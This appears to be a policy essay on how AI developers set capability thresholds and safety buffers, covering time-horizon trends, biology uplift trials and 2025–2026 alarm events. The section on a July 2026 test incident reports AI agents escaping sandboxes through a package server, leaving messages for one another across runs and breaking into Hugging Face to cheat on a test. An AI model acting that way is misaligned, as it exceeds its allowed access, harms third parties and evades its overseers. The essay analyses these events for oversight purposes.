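A tester who tries the whole task ten times with the 80% model will probably see ten failures. A tester who scores each step will see that the model is already competent and improving. This is a good argument for early-warning tests that measure parts of an attack. But an attack works only if every step does, so the jump in whole-task success from 1% to 36% is a real increase in risk, however the tester scores it. Scoring each step also depends on knowing the steps, and a model that finds a different route may be more dangerous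 than its scores on the expected one suggest.

OpenAI's experience with mathematics seems closer to a jump. Pachocki writes that the company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and that the groundbreaking results began once it moved to the model at about 0.76. An open problem is either solved or not, so perhaps partial credit would have shown steady progress beforehand. But Pachocki says it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky making the same point as a criticism. A smooth loss curve gives developers little warning if they learn only afterwards which abilities appear at each point.

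People have also tried to forecast dangerous abilities directly. In Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) found no strong dangerous abilities in the first Gemini models and asked professional forecasters when AI systems would score highly on their tests. The median dates ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the ability.

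For hacking, events so far are consistent with that range, since OpenAI judged in September 2026 that a model had reached its Critical cyber level. This is only a loose check, because the forecasters were predicting scores on Google's tests and OpenAI was applying its own threshold. The later dates can't be checked yet. A four-year range is also of limited use for placing a buffer. At tenfold growth a year, Anthropic's original sixfold margin lasted about nine months, so a forecast within the range could still be wrong by several times the length of the buffer.

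### Counting in hours of human work

METR measures what models can do more directly. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR calls this the model's 50% time horizon. If the horizon is *h*, the chance that the model completes a task of length *t* is roughly

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

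The constant *k* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50% for any value of *k*.

Time horizons have grown exponentially, so the trend is usually described by its doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at about 196 days for all models since 2019, but only 89 days for those since 2024. Anthropic has used a figure of about four months. According to Fudan University's summary of Anthropic's evidence, models went from tasks of roughly four minutes in March 2024 to the 12-hour level, a 180-fold increase, or 7.5 doublings. METR's estimate of about 12 hours was for a model from February 2026, so each doubling took about three months rather than four. Two endpoints are less reliable than a fitted line, but the difference shows how much a doubling time depends on which data points are used.

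The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete, a measure closer to an actual threat. It first estimated that this length doubled every eight months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Newer models exceeded the revised trend as well.

The doubling time determines how much warning a given margin provides. A factor of six is about 2.6 doublings (log₂ 6), so the margin lasts about 2.6 times the doubling time. The last column gives the margin a developer would need for a year of warning.

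| Trend | Doubling time | How long a sixfold margin lasts | Margin needed for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's first cyber estimate | 8 months | 20.7 months | 2.8x |
| METR, models since 2019 | 196 days | 16.6 months | 3.6x |
| AISI's revised cyber estimate | 4.7 months | 12.1 months | 5.9x |
| Anthropic's figure | 4 months | 10.3 months | 8x |
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | 7.6 months | 17x |

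A developer that relied on AISI's first estimate would have expected almost 21 months of warning from a sixfold margin. The revised estimate reduced that to 12 months, and the developer probably had less, because newer models were ahead of that trend. The warning time shrank although nobody had narrowed the margin or broken a rule, so a developer that measures its margin in task length should set its alarm using a faster trend than its best estimate, or review the alarm each time the trend changes.

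A sixfold margin in task length differs from Anthropic's old sixfold margin in effective compute. Under the usual assumptions, the first lasts about ten months if task length doubles every four months, and the second lasts about nine months if effective compute grows tenfold a year. These times are similar only by coincidence, and the two measures can move separately. Better training after pretraining can lengthen the tasks a model completes while its loss hardly changes, as happened between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

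Task length is also not the same as danger. A model that can do a week of programming may be no better at helping a novice grow a virus. The connection is stronger in cyber, because a long attack is itself a long software task, but someone still has to decide how many hours of expert work would correspond to severe harm.

### Running out of tasks

Suppose experts do settle on an operation that would take a skilled person 60 hours. With a sixfold buffer, the alarm would be set at 10 hours. METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its tests could therefore show that a model had reached the alarm, but above 16 hours they could not show whether it was at 20 hours or 60. The developer would be unable to track how fast the model was approaching 60 hours when it most needed to know.

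This happens because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes. If a model completes nearly everything, its horizon lies beyond the longest tasks, and METR has to extend the curve into a range where it has no data. Chance results on a few tasks can then change the estimate a lot. For example, a set might have ten tasks at its maximum length of eight hours. If a model's 80% horizon is always a fifth of its 50% horizon, a model that completes eight of the ten has an estimated 50% horizon of 40 hours, and one that completes nine has an estimated horizon of just over 100 hours. That one task changes the estimate by a factor of 2.6, which equals more than five months of progress if horizons double every four months.

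METR ran into this limit in June 2026 when it measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It got three incompatible values and did not consider them robust. A developer that has to rule out that its model has crossed a threshold would need to plan around the highest such value, while one that needs only a best estimate could pick a lower value and report that it was still comfortably inside its buffer.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to make. To extend the range to 60 hours, METR needs skilled people who will spend more than a week on a single task, preferably several per task because people work at different speeds. A new set that could reliably measure horizons up to 64 hours, rather than 16, would cover two more doublings. That is about eight months of progress if horizons double every four months, or six if they double every three.

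### Margins in days

A buffer is meant to give people time to respond, so a developer can commit to a length of time directly instead of measuring the buffer in other units. Anthropic made such a commitment on 30 November 2026 for models that could speed up AI research. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* reports that for the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to develop later models. Research on safety, alignment and security is exempt. In the second part of his essay on pacing AI development, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, argues for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human help.

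Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days and says that Anthropic may lengthen its own 14-day wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic's previous policy allowed about a month for a full assessment of a new model, so under the 14-day rule the model could begin work on its successor before an assessment of that length was finished. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time to finish the assessment and act on it.

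The rule also delays research by less than 14 days, because staff can keep using the previous model during the wait. If research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of *w* days delays the next model by *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

| Research speed with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
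| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help as they would have without it. A single new model presumably adds less than all AI help combined, so the present effect of the 14-day rule is probably closer to the top row. Anthropic loses a few days per model to the rule.

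The rule would matter much more if AI research became fully automatic. Without a wait, a model might produce a better successor in a week, and the successor might need only a few days to produce the next. With a 14-day wait, there can be at most 26 such generations in a year, however fast the models work. A 60-day wait allows six, and a 90-day wait allows four. Counting days is more useful here than measuring loss or task length because it requires no test of the model's ability and still works if every benchmark is obsolete. But a wait limits only the number of generations, so four a year could still be too many if each were a much larger improvement than the last.

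Faster progress also means that capabilities advance further during a fixed delay. If the doubling time for task length fell from four months to two, task length would grow by a factor of 2.8 during a 90-day wait, instead of 1.7. Pachocki thinks that AI could produce a sudden surge of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that AI-assisted work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. If a developer based its waiting period on this year's trend and progress then sped up, the same number of days could provide far less safety.

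Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and that it helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The delay is closer to a true buffer than the 14-day rule because it gives staff time to strengthen the safeguards before the more capable model exists.

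Outsiders have little way to check either promise. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. The company also decides which research counts as making models more capable and which as making them safer, and much of it could plausibly count as either. The post acknowledges some evidence that the postponement is real. Anthropic had told investors in October that it was delaying a new base model by more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

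Anthropic has begun to work with evaluators who have access like an employee's. They could check the dates in the company's records and see which jobs used the new model during its first 14 days. Checking dates is much easier than estimating a distance in effective compute, provided that someone outside the company is allowed to see the records.

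## Trials with people: do the warning signs track real danger?

Loss and task length measure a model on its own, but most misuse thresholds concern uplift, which is how much a model would help a person. A developer that tests only the model has to guess the uplift. The best evidence on how accurate such guesses are comes from biology, where researchers have given people models and measured what those people achieved.

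### What an exam leaves out

The simplest biology tests are multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is much harder. Its questions are about problems with laboratory procedures, often with images, and to answer correctly a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of these experts, according to METR (2026). Some developers also use planning tasks, in which the model or a person using it writes a complete plan for making a weapon.

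In an uplift trial, researchers give a model to one group of people, withhold it from a similar group, and compare the results. Anthropic argues that the second group should have internet access, because the internet is the easiest alternative for a would-be attacker to use.

A model can pass the exam and still give little uplift. An expert wrote each exam question, using the right technical terms and including the facts that matter. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it well enough to get a useful answer, and may not recognise a bad answer. Some skills are also hard to learn from text, such as keeping samples free of contamination. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore treats its VCT score as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack.

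### Anthropic's planning trial

In 2025 Anthropic ran a trial for Claude Opus 4 with groups of 8 to 10 people. They had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

Anthropic had decided in advance that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. The control group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. The uplift from Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, was 1.70 times. Every participant made at least one error that would have caused the plan to fail.

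Opus 4 was therefore within the acceptable range, but Anthropic thought the result was too close to rule out the ASL-3 threshold. This contributed to its decision to release the model with stronger safeguards. That caution was reasonable given the size of the trial. Anthropic reported each average as plus or minus 13 points. If the true averages were at opposite ends of those ranges, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 times (50/38) or as high as 6.3 times (76/12).

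The upper level, five times the control group's score, may have been impossible to reach, as Ho and Berg (2025) of the research organisation Epoch AI noticed in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. The control group scored 25%, and five times that is 125%. Anthropic did not give the range of possible scores, but if the maximum was 100%, no model could have raised the score more than fourfold in this trial. Anthropic also did not explain how it chose either level.

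Anthropic's other tests of Opus 4 gave mixed results. On one long virology task, the model's best score in five attempts was 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic took as a sign of ASL-3 ability. But on 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat the experts on only 17, one fewer than earlier Claude models and below Anthropic's warning threshold of 27. The VCT didn't help Anthropic decide, because its warning threshold was set at the experts' average and an older Claude model had already passed it.

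Few developers had any trial to compare with this one. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and listed a trial only for Anthropic, although Ho and Berg mention an earlier one for Meta's Llama 3.

### Novices with the same exams

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices some of the exams that developers give to models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did longer computer tasks, usually one each, with or without the models. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

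With AI, novices' accuracy rose roughly 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. The headline result, that they were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), exaggerates this change because 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

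Novices scored no higher on a long virology design task with AI (53.4%) than without it (58.2%). Everyone had received the scientific paper that described the method, so the models could not help by finding it. This result is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions. But it fits the idea that much of the measured uplift came from AI finding and explaining published information, help that people need less when they already have a good source.

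### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The strongest evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a trial that tested whether novices could do the physical work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on harmless versions of the tasks involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocols and no teaching beyond safety and a short course on using AI. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

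The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be chance, so this does not show that AI made people worse.

The rest of the results mostly favoured AI, though only slightly. In the cell task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more people in the AI group reached the step in 21 of them. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

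The participants' behaviour helps explain the small gain. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less confident that it was helping, and those without it grew more confident that it would have helped.

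Both trials used models of roughly the same generation, as did Anthropic's, so their results can be set side by side:

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Written weapon plan (Anthropic, Opus 4) | 25% | 63% | 2.5 |
| Producing a harmless virus (Hong and colleagues) | 12% | 18% | 1.5 |
| Growing cells (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
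| All three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The ratio falls as the task gets closer to real laboratory work. This is partly arithmetic, because a task that 55% of people can do without AI can't have an uplift above 1.8. The participants and scoring also differed. Even so, a prediction of the laboratory results based on the VCT scores would have been badly wrong.

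### The case that the alarms are too early

Ho and Berg argue against relying on exams. They examined the biology tests of eight AI companies and found that question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had already reached or passed expert level on most of the public sets, but Ho and Berg found it hard to tell what this meant for the risk of an attack. One set tests whether the model can find artificial mistakes added to published protocols, although a real attacker could download the correct protocol. The tests also provide little evidence about whether somebody could get a suitable laboratory without attracting attention.

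*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had already urged policymakers not to require assessments that lack a sound theory or method, and to find out more precisely how a model would add to physical harm. The laboratory trial supports this advice. Frameworks that treat an expert-level exam score as a sign of serious danger probably set their warning thresholds well below the point where a novice could carry out an attack.

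A large effect in the laboratory might lead to a smaller one in the world. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked biology experts and people with strong forecasting records what it would mean if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is only opinion, and these forecasters had overestimated how well both groups in the original trial would do. But it suggests a margin between the threshold and actual harm that tests of laboratory skill don't measure.

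Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Opus 4 was "largely justified". In their view, the tests gave no strong evidence that amateurs could build a weapon with AI, but the danger was plausible enough to warrant the precaution. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that uplift trials are the strongest evidence but argues that exams are still important as weaker evidence. A developer can give an exam to every new model, which it can't do with an eight-week trial, so exams are suitable for an alert threshold. Because they are weaker evidence, they are much less suitable for deciding that a model has reached a capability threshold.

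### The case that the trials can't rule out danger

The laboratory trial was too small because the tasks turned out to be harder than its designers expected. They had expected 18.8% of people to complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual sample-size formula, reliably detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% would take around 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part.

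The participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although many laboratory problems are easier to show than to describe. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. This elicitation gap, caused by the user, could shrink as people become more familiar with AI. However, people in the laboratory who used the models more were not clearly better at growing cells, which is some evidence against this explanation.

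Both trials tested novices, who often can't tell when a model is wrong. Trained biologists might gain more from the same answers because they can spot the errors. OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concern more capable attackers, and a null result for novices provides very little evidence about how much a model would help them.

The larger problem is the age of the models tested. When Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the newest model in their trial was already about six months old. Zhang and colleagues' study, published the same month, also used models from 2025. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models since. Because later models are unlikely to be less helpful, a finding of large uplift remains informative, but a finding of small uplift becomes less so with every release. Hong and colleagues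 warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

### What an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 permits

To rule out a dangerous level of uplift using the laboratory trial, a developer could compare its threshold with the estimate of 1.42 or, under the stricter rule described earlier, with the top of the interval. The last column below gives the chance that the true uplift is above the threshold, assuming the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

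| Threshold | Ruled out by the estimate (1.42)? | Ruled out by the top of the interval (2.62)? | Chance that the true uplift is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Yes | No | about 41% |
| 2 times | Yes | No | about 13% |
| 2.8 times | Yes | Yes | about 1.5% |
| 5 times | Yes | Yes | below 0.01% |

The developer can just about rule out Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times. It can't rule out a threshold of 2 times, even though the best estimate is well below that and the interval includes the possibility of no uplift. A developer that acts on a 1% chance of danger, as in the earlier example, would have to add safeguards even with the 2.8 threshold.

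The 2.8 threshold is also only roughly comparable, since Anthropic used it for scores on written plans. The interval describes a typical task, so the uplift on a particular task could be higher. For producing the virus, the trial's interval extends to 3.29, above the threshold. Gains could also multiply across the steps of an attack: three independent steps with an uplift of 1.42 each would give 2.9 overall. That did not happen with the three core tasks, for which the same statistical model estimated a combined uplift of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it can't settle the question for a complete attack.

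Finally, the developer has to apply the result to a newer model. The whole interval rises in proportion to uplift, so if the newer model provides over 7% more uplift, the top of the interval passes the threshold of 2.8. To rule out that a model released in late 2026 has reached the threshold, the developer would have to assume that more than a year of progress had increased uplift by less than 7%.

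## What happened when the alarms went off

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each announced that a model had set off an alert, or that they could not rule out that a model had reached a capability threshold. A safety buffer should give a developer time between the first warning and the threshold. Some of these developers had months, but in OpenAI's most serious case, the first specific warning was that the model might already be past the threshold.

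### Precautions in biology

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards. The results of Anthropic's uplift trial and other tests were too close to the biological weapons threshold for the company to rule out that the model had passed it, though it had not found that the model had. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

The safeguards were ready because Anthropic had about three months' notice. In February it had said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3. By release day it had classifiers that screened conversations about biological weapons in real time, and it limited how fast data could leave its servers, to slow down anyone copying the weights. But on 14 May, eight days before the release, it had also relaxed the ASL-3 standard, which no longer required security against sophisticated insiders.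 Anthropic may have had good reasons for the edit, but the timing makes it hard to know whether it would have been ready under the old wording.

OpenAI's first alarm was similar. In February 2025 the company reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. It later said that in June it had outlined the safeguards and extra tests it was preparing as its models approached the High threshold. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

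Two weeks later, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The model had reached Google's alert threshold for CBRN weapons, so Google added safeguards. In November, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level either.

None of the three companies went on to show that its model had passed the threshold. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found little benefit for novices, so these may have been false alarms, though the trial was too small to be conclusive. If so, the consequences were fairly minor, because each company could still release its model with extra safeguards. Once a developer has safeguards in place, it has less reason to find out whether it needed them, so we may never know how wide the margin was in any of these cases.

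Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and the higher one covers novel weapons. In June 2026 it published a system card, the safety report that comes with a new model, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In the card, Anthropic warned that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards, but concluded that the model had not crossed the higher threshold.

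Anthropic's 2025 policy had set its next CBRN threshold at substantial help for a moderately resourced state programme with expert staff. Mythos 5 might have crossed that threshold, or at least Anthropic might have struggled to rule it out. The lack of an alarm in June is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would have been under the old definition, though there is a case for reserving the highest level for the worst weapons.

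### Ruling out a threshold by opinion

Anthropic had more trouble with its threshold for automated AI research. When it tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model did so well on most of the automated tests that they no longer helped to rule out that it had crossed the threshold. The company relied in part on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

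People who work with a model every day notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses. But there were only 16 of these people, and they worked for the company that wanted to release the model. The question was also narrow, because a model could greatly speed up research without being able to replace any one person.

About nine months later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on models it expected to build. By then it had rewritten the threshold to include expected progress and had dropped the comparison with an entry-level researcher. The two statements therefore refer to different thresholds, and the time between them doesn't show how much warning the first one gave.

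### A High rating and a missing safeguard

Google's cyber alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro is the closest thing to a safety buffer working as designed. In June 2025, Google reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for the first critical cyber level and that a successor might reach the level itself within a few months. Google sped up its work on safeguards. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold, in November 2025 and February 2026, but Google judged both to be below the critical level.

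The warning therefore lasted at least eight months, which suggests Google had set its alert cautiously. It could also mean the critical level had moved further away. Google narrowed the definitions of its critical levels in September 2025, between the first alert and the second. It also introduced harder tests. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all the hard tasks in Google's older set but could not complete any in a newer set from start to finish. A harder test is the right response when a model has almost mastered the old one, but Google doesn't publish enough for outsiders to tell how much of the eight months came from the buffer and how much from the revisions.

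OpenAI had less time. In December 2025 it began planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity, and on 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High. This was again a precaution, because OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute that followed over which safeguards the rating required. A developer that uses a High-rated model heavily for internal research should have protection against the model acting deceptively or working against the developer. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI might have skipped this protection. OpenAI replied that its framework required it only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for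 long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy.

OpenAI's reading may have been correct, but it exposes a weakness in the rule. The safeguard depended on long-range autonomy, which the 2025 edition of OpenAI's framework treated only as a subject for research, with no capability threshold. OpenAI also applied the burden of proof differently in the two cases. It imposed the cyber rating because it could not show that the model was below the threshold, but it left out the safeguard because nobody had shown that the model was above a threshold for autonomy.

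### Twenty-five days with Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests on an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached its Critical level for cyber. It announced this the next day and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. A White House official confirmed to Axios that the company had told the administration it planned to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

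OpenAI spent the next three and a half weeks collecting evidence. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra took control much more often than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. During the test, it also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

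Experts then tested Astra on harder targets. It broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, in an attack that only required the browser to open a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra its first model to reach Critical.

The 25 days between the two announcements were the time OpenAI took to become confident that Astra had the ability. They were not a buffer, because Astra may well have had it from the start. The security was also not ready on 7 August. OpenAI made up for the missing buffer by stopping part of the work, and eleven days later its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of workloads were still on hold until they met the new standard.

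OpenAI had an earlier, less specific warning when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cyber, 208 days before the Critical rating. At the AI Security Institute's revised rate for cyber, the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so it would have grown by about 1.5 doublings, or a factor of 2.7, in that time. This figure is rough because the High rating was a precaution and newer models had been ahead of the trend. Still, a developer that expected a year between the High and Critical ratings would have been wrong.

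At least one news report blurred the difference between the two dates. Fortune (2026) wrote on 18 August that OpenAI had determined Astra to be a Critical risk, but the company's own post that day said only that it might be. The distinction matters because the framework requires a halt to development at Critical. OpenAI did not change its definition of Critical between the two dates.

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the rating, with several layers of protection in place. It needed more than one because the model did not refuse every harmful request. On a set of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If someone made ten such attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. For Sol the figure would be over 99%. OpenAI also ran classifiers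 on conversations and applied stricter rules to accounts it considered risky.

The Critical rating slowed Astra's release and restricted part of the model, but did not stop the release. Fortune (2026) reports that the model came out a few weeks late and that its most advanced cyber functions went first to a small group that included the US government and some companies. In its system card, OpenAI (2026) called Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed.

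### A breach during a test

In July 2026, two of OpenAI's earlier models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI had rated one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

In the test, ExploitGym, a model must exploit flaws in software and retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses for customers and relied on sandboxes, isolated computers with no direct internet access. But the sandboxes could reach a server that supplied software packages. In May, agents in earlier training runs had learned to leave messages for one another on this server and to reach the internet through it.

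The technical report that OpenAI published in August contains several missed warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package server | An internal team noticed at around this time |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | On-call staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and advised that the run did not have to stop |
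| 4 to 5 July | Overloaded the package server, which they had taken over | Took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked known routes |
| 7 to 8 July | Found a new way to the internet and rebuilt the message board | Had just resumed the cyber tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19 to 20 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | Detected the activity, linked it to Hugging Face and began containment |

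The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using the server as a message board. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand this, so they fixed the server and restarted the tests without dealing with the behaviour. The agents were back on the internet a day later.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They were trying to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the hidden answer, but some had read the public version of the test and concluded that they also had to show they had found it the intended way. OpenAI's version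 did not check how they had found the answer, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on test scores to trigger an alarm. No model had passed these tasks, yet agents working on them were finding unknown flaws in real products and combining them into an attack. They also shared discoveries between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, so they could do more together than any one agent could alone. A test that scores each agent separately will miss this combined ability, and OpenAI's thresholds describe what "the model" can do.

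### Had OpenAI already crossed a red line?

Several critics thought the internal model had reached Critical. OpenAI's policy was to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the model very much appeared to meet the definition of Critical. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this. In an update to its first announcement of the breach, OpenAI (2026) promised to review the incident with its safety groups under the framework. Its public summary a month later did not include a rating for the internal model.

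Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. One is the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems without human help. The breach doesn't clearly show this ability. The agents exploited unknown flaws in the package server and in Hugging Face's software, but these are only a few systems, and the flaws may not have included the most severe kind. The founder of the Midas Project thought a plain reading favoured the critics, but accepted that the wording left room for doubt.

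The other condition is the ability to devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. The breach fits this condition much better. The agents chose to attack Hugging Face without being told to, found their own way in and kept going for days. OpenAI could reply that the agents started with credentials that users had accidentally made public, or that Hugging Face was not hardened enough to count. Its later evidence for Astra came from a browser and an operating system with strong protections, which suggests that OpenAI reads "hardened" strictly. But the critics have the better case on the published wording.

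If High was the right rating, the breach exposes a different problem, which is that the safeguards for that level mainly apply at release. The damage happened during development, and the model mainly responsible was one that nobody planned to release. The disputed protection for internal use might have helped, and OpenAI could no longer argue that its models lacked long-range autonomy. But the monitors that read the models' reasoning did not run on these tests. In The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the company had underestimated what the model could do.

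The breach therefore supports the complaint that thresholds are too high, at least for harm on this scale. It is weaker evidence that they are too high for severe harm, which OpenAI's framework defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The agents caused far less harm than that, but they were looking for test answers, and an attacker with the same access could have had a worse purpose.

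OpenAI argues that the safeguards it uses for customers would have prevented the breach. In later tests, running a model with its normal product software and instructions could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff over a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI had used the investigation's findings to improve how well its monitor spots this type of behaviour, so the monitor may do worse on the next incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, which did not happen on 27 June.

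### Pauses and new rules

After discovering the breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Fortune called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier, smaller pause, in which OpenAI suspended internal access to a model trained for long tasks. That model had failed in ways that the company's pre-release tests had not covered.

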